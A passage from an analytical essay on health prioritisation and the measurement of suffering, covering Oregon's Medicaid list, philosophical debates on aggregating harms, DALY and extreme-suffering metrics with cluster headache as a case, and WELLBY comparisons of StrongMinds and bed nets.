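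Some people seem to hold that view. In 1996, Peter Ubel and colleagues asked 42 students how many cures of a lesser condition would equal saving ten people from fatal appendicitis. About 36% said that curing enough benign brain tumours that cause debilitating headaches would equal it, but that no number of cures for harmless cysts on the hand would. The sample was small, and the question was about total benefit, not about what one ought to do. In a 2007 survey of 827 Americans by Laura Damschroder and colleagues, 40% would cure ten people of quadriplegia rather than cure up to a million people of paralysis in one foot, while 7% said the same when the million had paralysed legs. Most of those who held out said that no number of people in the world would change their minds. Respondents to such surveys often contradict themselves, so the percentages are rough.

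Giving extra weight to severe illness isn't enough to respect this view. A Norwegian government committee proposed valuing a QALY up to three times as highly when it goes to someone with a large health burden. With Oregon's figures, tripling the value would raise the number of caps that do as much good as one operation from about 107 to about 320. The Dutch government came closer when it once announced a plan to stop paying for the treatment of very minor ailments, however cheap the treatment.

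### Categories, disability and the funding line

The Commission's next list, in 1991, contained 709 condition-treatment pairs. The commissioners assigned each pair to one of 17 categories and ranked the categories, drawing on public meetings. Treatments that prevent death and bring full recovery came first, maternity care second, and treatments that barely improve quality of life last. Within each category, the commissioners ranked pairs by expected benefit, then moved some by hand. Their staff thought these moves had affected about a quarter of the pairs, but the Office of Technology Assessment's *Evaluation of the Oregon Medicaid Proposal* (1992), written for Congress, found that 53% had moved at least 25 places and 24% at least 100. The measured benefit had little influence on a treatment's final position.

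Oregon needed federal permission to run Medicaid this way, and in August 1992 the health secretary, Louis Sullivan, refused it. In a legal analysis included in Terdal's (2024) submission, *Support for SB1508, banning Quality Adjusted Life Years in the Prioritized List*, his department found considerable evidence that the list rested on the premise that a disabled person's life is worth less than a non-disabled person's, contrary to the new Americans with Disabilities Act. The list drew on a telephone survey of the general public, and people without a disability tend to rate life with that disability as worse than people who have it do. When analysts replaced every survey value with a constant 0.5, more than 120 services moved at least 30 places, and one moved 161, though Oregon's lawyers said the survey had only a limited effect. The department also objected that the state would cover liver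 transplants for cirrhosis (line 366) unless alcohol had caused it (line 690, below the funding cutoff at line 587).

The commissioners denied any bias but took the survey out. Baker reports that Robert Kaplan, who had developed the quality scale for Oregon, was angry because the change devalued treatments that improve a disabled person's condition without curing it. Both the charge of bias and Kaplan's objection had merit. If a year with a disability scores 0.6, saving the life of someone who has it gains fewer QALYs than saving the life of someone without it. If the year scores 1, the two lives count equally, but relieving the disability gains no QALYs. The conflict arises because the same number measures both how much a condition matters and how much it is worth to keep alive the person who has it.

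The Clinton administration approved a revised plan in 1993. The Commission later rebuilt the list around nine categories, with weights from 100 (maternity and newborn care) down to 1 (inconsequential care). To rank a treatment, it adds up several scores, including one for pain and suffering, and multiplies the sum by the category weight, the treatment's effectiveness and how often patients need it. It uses cost only to break ties. The choice of category can affect the result more than the suffering score does. For example, a painful, non-fatal condition might get 4 points for lost healthy life, the maximum 5 for suffering and 0 for everything else, and have a treatment that scores 4 for effectiveness and that every patient needs. In the category for curing non-fatal conditions, which has a weight of 20, the result is 20 × 9 × 4 = 720. Ignoring the suffering would lower it to 320, while moving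 the treatment to chronic disease management, which has a weight of 75, would raise it to 2,700.

The new method matched the commissioners' judgement better. According to the State of Oregon's *Prioritization Methodology*, the commissioners had to adjust fewer than 5% of lines by hand, compared with more than 70% under the old method. But the new method didn't save much money. DiPrete and Coffman put the cost of the funded treatments at about 90% of the whole list's, partly because much expensive care ranks high.

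Oregon is due to stop using the funding line, the part of the scheme that attracted the most attention, on 1 January 2027. The federal agency that oversees Medicaid set this date when it renewed the state's permission in 2022. According to the Oregon Health Authority's letter to legislators (2026), the federal agency has confirmed that Oregon may not refuse a treatment because of its rank on the list. Federal rules require Medicaid to cover a set of medically necessary services, but Oregon had been refusing some treatments for falling below the line even though they met its own definition of medically necessary. The list has 641 lines, of which the state funds 470, according to the draft phase-out plan in Wilson's *Notice of Intent* (2026). The state will keep the list as guidance on which treatments are medically necessary. It expects the extra coverage to raise its payments to health plans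 by only about 0.7%.

A state working group voted six to two, with three abstentions, to keep the list if possible, according to the Oregon Health Authority's *Benefit Update Project Workgroup Recommendations* (2025). All six members in favour came from organisations that manage medical or dental care under Medicaid, and the two against came from a disability rights group and a legal aid organisation. In COHO's *Work Group Mounts Effort to Save Oregon's Prioritized List* (2025), which puts the health plans' case, one of the six, Jeanne Savage, worried that politicians would now decide what to cover instead of clinicians weighing evidence. The plans have an interest in clear grounds for refusing claims, but that doesn't make her worry unreasonable. A bill to write the transition away from the list into state law failed in 2026, and the health authority went ahead under its existing powers.

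### Whether suffering adds up across people

In *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977), John Taurek denies that there is any total to maximise. He imagines a dose of a drug that could save either one person, who needs all of it, or five others, who need a fifth each. If all six are strangers, he would toss a coin to give each an even chance. Each of the six stands to lose one life, and nobody stands to lose five. He says the same about pain, arguing that a thousand people's mild headaches do not add up to a migraine because nobody has the migraine.

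If that is right, there is no global suffering to measure. Derek Parfit replied that a sum of pains can be worse than one pain without anyone feeling the sum, just as a crowd can weigh ten tonnes although nobody in it does. Taurek could accept that pains add up and still ask why the total should matter to anybody. Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon argue that a coin toss seems fair when one person's life is at stake on each side, but that a second person added to one side can fairly complain if the coin is still tossed, because the decision is made exactly as it would have been without them. Defenders of Taurek answer that the toss gives everyone an even chance, while always saving the larger group gives the lone person none.

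Taurek's view also permits public bodies to consider numbers in some cases. He allowed that people who jointly own a rescue service might each have agreed beforehand to a policy of saving the larger group, since this would give each of them a better chance of being saved. Oregon's taxpayers could make a similar argument about their Medicaid budget, although many of them will never be on Medicaid.

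Scanlon's own example, from *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), concerns unequal harms. Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station during a World Cup match. Equipment has crushed his hand and is giving him extremely painful electric shocks. The match has an hour left, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him at once, whether a million people are watching or a hundred million. On his theory, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and objections to a principle have to come from individuals. Jones can object to an hour of agony, which is a much stronger objection than any viewer has, and the viewers may not combine their objections.

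Measuring only suffering is not enough to reach Scanlon's verdict without his theory. Such a measure ignores the pleasure fans lose when they miss the winning goal, but it counts their frustration, because frustration feels bad. With enough fans, their total frustration again outweighs Jones's suffering.

Kamm holds that some benefits are irrelevant when a life is at stake. If a doctor can save either of two people, and saving one would also cure a bystander's sore throat, the sore throat should not determine who is saved, though a bystander's lost leg might. Alex Voorhoeve turned this idea into a general rule in 2014. Under his rule, a person's claim to help is stronger the more they stand to gain and the worse off they are. A claim counts only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim it competes with, and the decision-maker should satisfy the greatest sum of the claims that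 count.

Voorhoeve finds the threshold by asking when a person may decently put their own treatment ahead of saving a stranger's life. Someone with a tumour that causes constant, disabling headaches could permissibly pay for their own cure instead of the stranger's life-saving operation, so curing enough such tumours can outweigh saving a life. Paying to remove a harmless cyst while the stranger died would be indecently selfish, so saving a life outweighs removing any number of cysts. Tooth caps presumably fall below the threshold too. This explains the pattern in the surveys without attributing it to a failure to grasp large numbers.

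The drawback is that these verdicts can be circular. For example, a thousand moderate ailments might outweigh one life, and a million minor ailments might outweigh the thousand moderate ones. But minor ailments are irrelevant when compared with a life, so the life outweighs the million minor ailments. No set of numbers or ranked list can represent all three verdicts, because any that matched the first two would also place the million minor ailments above the life. A treatment's position on Oregon's list doesn't depend on what else the money might buy, but on Voorhoeve's view, whether the claims of people with minor ailments count depends on who else needs help.

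Marc Fleurbaey and Bertil Tungodden proved a more general result in 2010. They describe two tyrannies. Under one, a single person must accept a huge sacrifice so that enough others can each receive a tiny gain. Under the other, any number of people must make large sacrifices so that one badly-off person can receive a tiny gain. They showed that a ranking which meets some plausible-looking consistency conditions cannot avoid both. (A related puzzle proceeds by small steps from mild pain to extreme pain.)

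Patrick Tomlin found another difficulty in 2017. Keep the same exchange rates and let two groups compete for help.

| Group 1 | Group 2 | Whom Voorhoeve's rule helps |
|---|---|---|
| A million minor ailments | A thousand moderate ailments | Group 1 |
| The same, plus one life | The same, plus one life | Group 2 |

Adding a life to each side should apparently change nothing. But the minor ailments in group 1 are now weighed against a life, so they no longer count, while the moderate ailments in group 2 still do. One could instead test every claim against the strongest claim on either side. Then adding a member in mortal danger to group 1 alone would make that group lose, because its minor ailments would no longer count and the thousand moderate ailments in group 2 would outweigh the one life.

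Voorhoeve accepts the circle. He holds that what we owe people depends on who is competing for help, so a preference between two options may properly change when a third appears. Bastian Steuwer tries to answer Tomlin's objection by first balancing equal claims against each other. In the second row of the table, the two lives cancel out and group 1 wins as before. This works well for the example, but the rule is more complicated and still does not yield a single ranking.

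Alastair Norcross thinks all this effort is unnecessary. In *Comparing Harms* (1997) he argues that some finite number of mild headaches is worse than one death, and that most people already accept trades of this kind. For example, a lower national speed limit would save lives, but few people think a country must introduce one, even though the higher limit gives each driver only a little convenience.

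The usual reply is that nearly everyone who bears the risk of fast traffic also benefits from it. A driver who later dies in a crash may have had good reason to prefer the higher limit, whereas Jones gets nothing from the football. That difference is real, but it doesn't apply to everyone killed by fast traffic, since some are small children who benefit little from shorter commutes.

Joe Horton's *Always Aggregate* (2018) uses risk to attack partial aggregation as a whole. In a simplified version, a doctor sees a million patients, each with a migraine and a one in a million risk of death, and can give each patient either a pill for the migraine or a pill for the risk. Any of them might sensibly choose the migraine pill, just as people accept a small risk of death when they drive to a pharmacy for aspirin. If the doctor gives it to all of them, about one patient will probably die so that a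 million can avoid a migraine. Someone who thinks that no number of migraines can outweigh a death has to say either that the doctor was right in each case but wrong overall, or that she should have refused the migraine pill to patients who reasonably wanted it.

Some defenders of partial aggregation accept giving everybody the first pill, because they think a person's claim depends on their prospects at the time of the decision. No patient had a strong claim to the other pill, because each faced only a tiny risk. But if a blood test could show which patient was going to die, that patient would have an overwhelming claim, and the doctor would have to save them even if everyone else were left with a migraine. The test doesn't change how many people would die or suffer under either policy, so a measure based only on outcomes would rank the two policies the same way before and after it.

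## The disability-adjusted life year and the proposal to count extreme suffering separately

Oregon used QALYs to measure how much health a treatment adds. The disability-adjusted life year, or DALY, measures how much health illness and early death take away, and it comes closer than any other unit to giving one total for the whole world. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation uses it in the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD). The latest version, GBD 2023, compares hundreds of diseases and injuries in nearly every country. Husøy, Adarmouch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Headache disorders and the Global Burden of Disease study* that health ministries, funders and the World Health Organization use the study's rankings to decide which disorders to spend money on.

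The DALY has two parts:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability.

The study calculates the first part from a person's age at death, as the number of years someone of that age could still expect to live where death rates are lowest. The second part is the time a person spends ill multiplied by a disability weight, which runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad for health as death.

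Suppose a woman has migraines from the age of 20 to 60 and dies suddenly at 70. People with migraine spend about 8.5% of their time in an attack on average, or 31 days a year, which comes to 3.4 years over the 40 years she has them. GBD uses a weight of 0.441 for time in an attack, so her migraines count as 3.4 × 0.441 = 1.5 years lived with disability. If the table gives a 70-year-old another 18 years, her death adds 18, for a lifetime total of 19.5 DALYs. Her attacks make up about 8% of that total. The total leaves out the time she spent dreading the next attack, because the study counts only the attacks.

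### Where the weights come from

In the 1990s version of the study, health professionals chose the weights by trading off numbers of people with different conditions. The total also included two other value judgements, a weight for age and a discount rate of 3% a year. The age weight made a year at 25 count for about 1.5 years and a year at 5 or 70 for about 0.7. With discounting but no age weight, the death of a newborn with 80 years ahead counted about 1.3 times as much as the death of an adult with 40 years ahead. With neither adjustment, it counts twice as much. GBD 2010 dropped both, on the view that the DALY should describe lost health and that others should decide whose health matters most, and when.

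GBD 2010 also used the judgments of the public instead of those of the professionals. Joshua Salomon and colleagues interviewed about 14,000 people in Bangladesh, Indonesia, Peru, Tanzania and the United States, and surveyed another 16,000 online. Most questions described two people with different health problems and asked which of them was healthier. The more evenly the answers split, the closer the two conditions probably are in severity. A statistical model turned these splits into distances between conditions.

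Distances alone don't show where full health and death belong, so some online respondents also compared two health programmes. One prevented 1,000 people from getting a rapidly fatal illness, and the other prevented a larger number from getting a lifelong but nonfatal illness. If someone thinks that preventing 2,500 cases of the nonfatal illness does as much good as preventing 1,000 deaths, their answer implies a weight of 0.4 for that illness. Surveys of another 30,000 or so Europeans refined the weights for GBD 2013, and the study still uses the headache weights from that revision.

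The descriptions given to respondents had to be short and avoid subjective terms, and Husøy and colleagues doubt that they capture how headaches affect people. Tension-type headache, described as a "moderate headache that also affects the neck", has a weight of 0.037, a twelfth of migraine's. Yet many people who have it report throbbing and sensitivity to noise, which appear only in the description of migraine. Setting the weights from patients' own reports would be a major change of method.

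It would also lower some weights and raise others. Patients often rate life with a disability as better than the public imagines, as the dispute in Oregon showed. But people with extreme pain tend to complain that nobody who hasn't felt it understands how bad it is.

Asking who is healthier is also different from asking who is suffering more. GBD's weight for the last phase of a terminal illness is 0.540 with pain medication and 0.569 without it. Respondents may have felt that a dying person is about as unhealthy either way. On these figures, relieving a patient's pain for the last month of life averts 0.0024 DALYs (0.029 ÷ 12), or about 21 hours of healthy life. Preventing the death of a child who would have lived another 80 years would count as much as relieving the pain of about 33,000 dying people for a month each.

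### Worse than death

Some people in extreme pain would rather be dead, and the DALY can't represent this. A patient might prefer a painless death to living through the last year of her illness. At the maximum weight of 1, that year adds 1 DALY whether she lives through it or dies at its start. At any lower weight, the death counts as the greater loss. The weight would have to be above 1 to match her own ranking.

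The surveys could not have found a weight above 1. The questions that fixed the ends of the scale compared a programme that prevented 1,000 deaths with one that spared at least 1,500 people a lifelong illness. Respondents therefore could not answer that sparing 500 people the illness would do more good than preventing the deaths. In any case, the statistical model kept every weight between 0 and 1.

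Other health measures count some states as worse than death. A set of British values for EQ-5D, a questionnaire widely used to calculate QALYs, puts the worst state of health at −0.594, so a year in it counts as a loss of about 1.6 healthy years. Even with that limit, the measured burden of conditions whose worst moments are short would change little.

In *From Ethics to Action*, a chapter of his book *The Tango of Ethics*, Leighton (2023) argues that the DALY neglects suffering, which he considers most important. Leighton founded the advocacy group Organisation for the Prevention of Intense Suffering (OPIS). He points out that anencephaly, in which a baby is born without part of the brain, is entirely disabling but apparently involves no suffering, while some very painful conditions leave people able to function most of the time. If a patient kills themselves to escape the pain, a DALY total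 that traced the suicide to its cause would mostly reflect the years of life lost, and the suffering that led to the suicide would add very little.

A defender of the DALY can fairly answer that it was designed to measure health, not suffering. That is a good answer for an epidemiologist, but it doesn't help a funder who uses DALYs because no comparable figures for suffering exist.

### Counting suffering instead

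In 2018 Felicia Knaul and colleagues, working on a commission set up by *The Lancet*, defined "serious health-related suffering" as suffering that comes with illness or injury, cannot be relieved without medical help, and interferes with a person's physical, social or emotional functioning. They estimated that more than 25 million of the people who died in 2015 had experienced it, including 2.5 million children. A 2025 update estimated that it affected about 73.5 million people in 2021, including those who survived the year. That was 74% more than in 1990, while the world's population grew by about half over the same period.

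These counts of people don't distinguish bad suffering from the worst. The commission also proposed a suffering-adjusted life year, modelled on the DALY, with weights for intensity. Leighton would leave out the years of life lost, since the dead don't suffer, and call the remainder Years Lived with Suffering. He thinks no weights could adequately combine mild, moderate and severe suffering, so he proposes two further measures alongside it. Years Lived with Severe Suffering cover time at about 7 or above on a scale from 0 to 10, and Days Lived with Extreme Suffering cover time at about 9 or above. The last measure uses days so that short episodes remain visible. He wants more attention to those who suffer most, without a major shift of money away from people who suffer moderately.

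Like the earlier rule that counted people brought below 70, these two measures need only an ordinal scale, as long as a 9 means the same for everyone. But they depend heavily on where the threshold is. If extreme suffering starts at 9, a drug that lowers an attack from 10 to 9 counts as preventing none of it, while one that lowers an attack from 9 to 8.9 counts as preventing all of it.

### Cluster headache

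Cluster headache is the usual example of what the DALY misses. According to the clinical guideline *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, attacks cause sudden pain around one eye or temple, last from 15 minutes to 3 hours, and occur from once every other day to eight times a day. A bout can last from a week to most of a year. The condition leads 55% of patients to consider suicide, according to the guideline. Mark Burish and colleagues surveyed 1,604 patients, who rated the pain 9.7 out of 10 on average. Those who had also been through labour rated labour pain 7.2, and those who had had a gunshot wound rated that pain 6.0.

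GBD does not include the condition. Fewer than one person in a thousand has it, and Husøy and colleagues say that reliable estimates would probably require samples of more than 100,000 people in several parts of the world. Mario Peres, a neurologist who has contributed to GBD, has proposed including it with a disability weight of 0.70, which would be among the highest in the study.

This would make the condition visible but would barely change the totals. Alfredo Parra estimated by simulation that the world's roughly three million adult patients spend 74,200 person-years in attacks each year. At a weight of 0.70, that is about 52,000 DALYs, against 43 million for migraine. Even at the maximum weight of 1, it would be under 0.2% of migraine's total. An hour of cluster headache would need a weight of about 580 for the two totals to be equal.

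Parra also calculated Leighton's measures. In the simulation, patients spent about 46,200 person-years at 7 or above and 13,600 at 9 or above. The second figure equals nearly 5 million Days Lived with Extreme Suffering a year. A later version, published in a journal, lowered the time at 7 or above to about 36,000 person-years and the time at 9 or above to about 3.1 million days. OPIS then ran an online survey in which 45 people with cluster headache estimated how long they had spent at each level of suffering over a year, and their answers imply a much larger burden.

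| Estimate | Extreme suffering per patient per year | Worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Parra's first simulation | 1.6 days | 5 million days |
| Parra's journal version | about 1 day | 3.1 million days |
| OPIS survey | 112 days | about 500 million days |

The survey figure is almost certainly too high. Many respondents came from patient groups, and people probably assigned a 9 or 10 to whole weeks that contained a few dreadful hours. OPIS calculated that someone with three hours of severe attacks a day for three months a year would have about 11 days of extreme suffering, and someone with such attacks all year would have about 45. But the simulation's figure may be too low, because it counts only pain during attacks and leaves out the fear between them. Pain diaries don't show which figure is closer. In one study, 69% of patients rated a typical untreated attack at 9 or above, while in another,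 where patients treated most of their attacks, the median was about 7.

This hundredfold disagreement comes partly from measuring different things and could shrink with better surveys. The comparison with migraine is a bigger problem. About 1.16 billion people have migraine, and together they spend about 98 million person-years in attacks each year. If one in 7,200 of those hours reached 9 out of 10 for pain, migraine would cause as much extreme suffering as cluster headache does in Parra's first simulation. Nobody knows whether that many do. Of 506 patients in Burish's survey who had experienced both conditions and rated cluster headache at 10, only eight rated their migraines at 9 or above, but that is still a far larger share than one in 7,200. This is only a hint, because people's ratings of a condition as a whole are a poor guide to the share of hours they spend at that level. Someone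 whose worst pain has been migraine might also rate it 9 when a cluster headache patient would rate the same pain 5.

A separate count of extreme suffering may therefore rank the common condition first again. But it clearly shows how much worse off the average cluster headache patient is. The effect per patient is often more useful than the world total to someone deciding whether to pay for oxygen or a new drug.

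### The case for priority

Measuring extreme suffering separately leaves open how much priority it should have. Karl Popper wrote that "pain cannot be outweighed by pleasure". Taken literally, this would apply to a stubbed toe as well as to torture. Most people who now defend a similar view restrict it to suffering beyond some threshold, which they give lexical priority over any amount of milder suffering or happiness.

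In *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*, Vinding sets the threshold at suffering that the person enduring it judges, at that moment, to be so bad that nothing could ever outweigh it. He would minimise such suffering before doing anything else. His main example is Dax Cowart, a young man who was burned over two thirds of his body in a gas explosion in 1973. Cowart asked to die, but doctors treated him by force for ten months. He later became a lawyer, married and considered himself happy, but still said that no happiness could make up for what he had gone through.

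Cowart's case is powerful because he held to his judgement for years afterwards. But the principle also covers momentary judgements, which can conflict with what the same person thinks the next day. In the OPIS survey, 42 people who currently had cluster headaches rated their satisfaction with life at 5.5 out of 10 on average, slightly above the 4.8 for all respondents. Some of them have probably thought during an attack that nothing could be worth the pain. It isn't obvious why that thought should overrule their view of their lives on other days.

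Vinding sees a related problem in that somebody might have an experience so wonderful that they judge it to outweigh even the worst suffering. That judgement and the sufferer's can't both be right. Vinding doubts that such experiences exist, but says that if they do, we should side with the people who are worst off. He compares this to deciding whether two children should both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it, when one would love it and the other would find it very unpleasant. Most people would keep both off, and many would say the same however many eager children joined the first. Common sense may be less consistent than this suggests, since families regularly take a carsick child on a trip that everyone else enjoys. The example still shows that the principle rests on a choice about whom to sympathise with, as well as on what sufferers report.

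### Mogensen's argument

Mogensen (2022), in *The weight of suffering*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on anybody's judgement in the moment. He shows that it follows from five assumptions, each of which many people would accept:

1. Of any two populations, one is at least as good as the other (completeness).
2. When one population is at least as good as a second, and the second is at least as good as a third, the first is also at least as good as the third (transitivity).
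3. Adding the same people to both sides of a comparison doesn't change the result (separability).
4. Some number of tortured lives is worse than any number of lives that are only just not worth living.
5. However many good lives one adds to a population, adding enough bad lives along with them makes the outcome worse overall, even if each bad life is only just not worth living.

The conclusion is that there is a kind of life so bad that adding even one makes the outcome worse, no matter how many happy lives are added with it.

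The first half of the proof reduces "some number of tortured lives" in the fourth assumption to one. Suppose, for contradiction, that one tortured life is at least as good as some number k of barely bad lives. By separability, we can add the same lives to both sides of this comparison. Adding one tortured life shows that two tortured lives are at least as good as k barely bad lives plus one tortured life. Adding k barely bad lives instead shows that one tortured life plus k barely bad lives is at least as good as 2k barely bad lives. By transitivity, two tortured lives are at least as good as 2k barely bad lives. Repeating this shows that, for any number n, n tortured lives are at least as good as nk barely bad lives. But by the fourth assumption, this must be false for some n. So, by completeness, a single tortured life is worse than any number of barely bad lives.

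The second half brings in the happy people. However many there are, the fifth assumption implies that adding them along with some number of barely bad lives is worse than adding nobody. Since one tortured life is worse than all those barely bad lives together, replacing them with the tortured life makes the outcome even worse.

Mogensen doesn't endorse the conclusion or think that intuition directly supports it. In Ursula Le Guin's story about the city of Omelas, everyone's happiness depends on the misery of one child locked in a cellar, and some citizens walk away when they learn of it. Mogensen thinks that readers who sympathise with those citizens are reacting to the wrong done to the child, rather than expressing a belief that no amount of happiness outweighs her suffering. He no longer shares their reaction when he imagines that the child lives in a far-off country, and that the city's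 happiness doesn't depend on her suffering but would be lost in the effort to rescue her.

Giving up the assumption of completeness is of limited help. The proof then shows only that some number of tortured lives can't be compensated, and that number might be as large as ten billion. But on one estimate the expected number of future people is 10²⁸, so the threshold would be reached if even a billionth of a billionth of them were tortured.

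The most natural way to reject the fourth assumption is to accept that enough lives that are almost worth living would be worse than ten billion lives of unrelieved agony. Tim Mulgan discussed this "Reverse Repugnant Conclusion" in 2002 and found it as repugnant as the more famous Repugnant Conclusion, though a few philosophers say they can't see what is wrong with it.

Philosophers have discussed the remaining assumption, the fifth, much less. One can reject it by measuring welfare with two numbers, the first for what is deep and important in a life and the second for more trivial goods and bads. The outcome with the higher total on the first number is better, and the second total only breaks ties. If a barely bad life scores 0 on the first number, a single life with a positive first number outweighs any quantity of barely bad lives. Southan notes in a summary of the paper that happy lives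 might then outweigh tortured ones after all. The choice also affects how one judges the world now. Mogensen thinks that most animals' lives, if they are bad, may be only barely bad, because so many animals die very young. There are so many of these lives that the fifth assumption could imply that the world is bad on balance, while rejecting it would let the best human lives outweigh them all.

None of this directly supports counting days of extreme suffering, because Mogensen's argument concerns whole lives, and a person with a few terrible days a year may have a good life. Extending the argument to days would require defending versions of the fourth and fifth assumptions that apply to moments. Those versions are more open to doubt, because people do accept some agony for the sake of the rest of their lives.

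### Small steps down from agony

Vinding's view and Mogensen's fourth assumption both imply that some harms are so bad that no amount of a much milder harm can equal them. Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels developed an argument that challenges this. Two hours of pain at 9.9 out of 10 seem worse than one hour at 10, and four hours at 9.8 seem worse still. If doubling the duration always more than makes up for a drop of a tenth of a point, then after ninety steps the hour at 10 is less bad than 2⁹⁰ hours (about 1.2 × 10²⁷) of pain at 1, a level one would hardly notice.

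Temkin and Rachels accept each step but reject the last comparison, and conclude that "worse than" is not transitive. If they are right, there can be no metric for suffering, because "greater than" is transitive for numbers. Mogensen says he can't take seriously the idea of giving up transitivity. One could instead accept the last comparison, as Alastair Norcross does for headaches and death. Those who want to keep both transitivity and lexical priority have to reject one of the steps.

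Gustaf Arrhenius and Wlodek Rabinowicz showed that if the ranking is complete and transitive, and some amount of the worst pain in the chain is worse than any amount of the mildest, there must be two neighbouring levels where some amount of the worse pain is worse than any amount of the slightly milder one. If separability also holds, the doubling step from Mogensen's proof implies that a single hour at the worse level outweighs any number of hours at the milder one. For example, if the two levels were 9 and 8.9, one hour at 9 would be worse than a million years at 8.9.

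Vinding puts a break at the point where the sufferer stops thinking anything could outweigh the pain, and he argues that this change may matter even if the intensity has hardly increased. He accepts that a split second of suffering beyond this point is worse than any duration of intense suffering short of it. He adds that in real life people who suffer intensely for long enough will almost certainly cross the line, so the comparison would rarely arise. This is reasonable as practical advice, but it won't persuade anyone who finds the theoretical comparison absurd.

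Another reply gives up completeness and allows that, somewhere along the chain, a longer period of slightly milder pain may be incomparable with the shorter, more intense one. One hour then never suddenly outweighs a million years. But at some step, no duration of the next milder pain can exceed a certain amount of the more intense one, so the break is gentler but still there. This is probably the most attractive reply, though it leaves a gap in the ranking where a metric would need a number.

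### Small risks of agony

Lexical priority also causes trouble when outcomes are uncertain, as Michael Huemer argued in 2010. Suppose a health service can either relieve ten million people of moderate headaches or reduce one person's risk of an hour of agony by one in a billion. If it must first minimise the expected amount of agony, it has to choose the second. Nearly everything a health service does changes somebody's risk of agony a little, so moderate pain would almost never affect its decisions.

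Ignoring very small risks, say those below one in a million, makes the verdict depend on whether treatments are judged separately or together. Two treatments might each carry a risk of 0.6 in a million and each spare thousands of people a headache. Each is acceptable on its own, but doing both carries a risk of about 1.2 in a million, which exceeds the limit. If the limit applies to the whole plan instead, whether a doctor may prescribe a drug depends on what every other doctor is prescribing.

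Seth Lazar and Chad Lee-Stronach argued in 2019 that ordinary expected utility theory can accommodate priorities of this kind. One way is to let the total badness of headaches approach a ceiling as their number grows. If the ceiling is 100 and an hour of agony counts as 101, then an hour of agony that is certain to happen is worse than any number of headaches, but a one in a billion chance of it counts for almost nothing. This avoids the absurd result for the health service. It also means that the billionth headache adds almost nothing to the total, although it hurts as much as the first. How much one person's headache matters then depends on how many other people have one, which violates separability, the third of Mogensen's assumptions.

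Leighton avoids the problem by keeping the measures separate and not specifying how to trade one against another. A health service could publish all three and use its judgement, but it would then have no single number to minimise.

### The empty world

Smart's objection to Popper, that minimising suffering favours a painless end to all life, also applies to the threshold version. In any long future, some people's lives will almost certainly fall below the threshold. If nothing can compensate for even one such life, it would be better if nobody were ever born again.

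Mogensen mentions two replies. The first is that the threshold could be so low that we can't be confident anyone will ever fall below it. This works only by making the view nearly irrelevant, since it would then not apply to most of the suffering its supporters care about. The second is that a ranking of outcomes doesn't by itself determine what anyone should do. People may have strong reasons to preserve humanity that don't depend on how good the total is, and the duty not to kill is an obvious reason not to empty the world by force.

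Simon Knutsson has answered that ordinary utilitarians face a similar problem. If someone could painlessly kill everyone and replace them with happier beings, maximising total welfare would require it. His reply is fair against utilitarians who use the objection, but it doesn't make either conclusion easier to accept, and it doesn't answer critics who reject both theories.

Leighton gives a practical reply. People have strong intuitions in favour of continuing to live and against knowingly causing harm, and he thinks that ignoring these intuitions would itself cause suffering, especially if it led to conflict. A movement that tried to end the world would very likely fail and make things worse on the way. That seems right, but it doesn't address the imaginary case in which the end is certain, instant and painless. In that case, the number of days lived with extreme suffering would fall to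 zero, the best possible result on that measure. The DALY total would include everyone's early death that year, but it too would be zero from the following year. Someone who treats either number as one piece of evidence among several can also consider people's right to go on living, but someone whose only objective is to minimise the number cannot.

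## The WELLBY: comparing therapy with bed nets

DALY weights are based on how unhealthy the public judges a condition to be, while the wellbeing-adjusted life year, or WELLBY, uses people's reports about their own lives. Researchers ask people to rate their overall life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and one WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year. Someone who drops from 7 to 6.5 for two years loses one WELLBY. Happier Lives Institute's *Living Review of WELLBY Cost-Effectiveness Analyses* (2026) cites evidence that, in rich countries, people with depression score about 1.3 points lower than others and unemployed people about 0.5 lower, but a doubling of income is associated with an increase of only 0.2 points.

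Anything that changes people's answers counts, so evaluators can use the unit to compare a debt advice service with a park or a hospital. In July 2021 the UK Treasury published guidance on wellbeing for its Green Book, the manual that officials use to appraise public spending. New Zealand's Treasury followed in 2022. The Happier Lives Institute applies the unit to charities. Its review collects 24 estimates from four groups of evaluators, with costs that run from $9.49 to $8,691 per WELLBY. Much of this range comes from where the charities work, since help costs more in Britain than in Uganda. The review leaves out charities that mainly save lives, because valuing extra years of life raises further philosophical questions. But donors still have to choose between saving lives and improving them, and they have argued most about the choice between therapy and bed nets.

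### StrongMinds and the Against Malaria Foundation

StrongMinds treats depression, mainly among women in Uganda and Zambia. Lay workers with some training lead therapy groups that meet for 90 minutes a week over six weeks. The Against Malaria Foundation pays for insecticide-treated nets, which protect people from mosquitoes while they sleep.

In 2022, the institute estimated that StrongMinds produced about 13 WELLBYs per client, including the benefit to the client's household. Trials of similar therapy suggested that a course improved a client's mental health by 1.7 standard deviations, added up over the years the effect lasted. (A standard deviation measures how widely scores vary between people. Expressing results this way lets researchers combine trials that used different questionnaires.) The institute assumed that each of the other people in the household, nearly five on average, got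 53% of the client's benefit. It then converted the household's total to WELLBYs by counting one standard deviation as 2.17 points of life satisfaction.

GiveWell, an American organisation that recommends charities to donors, redid the calculation in March 2023 and arrived at less than 2.

| Estimate for StrongMinds | WELLBYs per client | Cost per client | WELLBYs per $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The institute, 2022 | 13.2 | $170 | 77 |
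| The institute, after correcting an error | 10.5 | $170 | 62 |
| GiveWell, March 2023 | 1.8 | $105 | 17 |
| The institute, November 2024 | 1.8 | $45 | 40 |

GiveWell's largest objection was to the household figure of 53%, which came from three small studies. Two of them had treated mothers or other carers of children with serious illnesses, and those children probably depended on their carers more than a typical client's family does. In the third, which had treated children after road accidents, the parents' depression was counted as improving when it had got worse. Correcting that error brought the figure down to 38%, and GiveWell guessed 15%.

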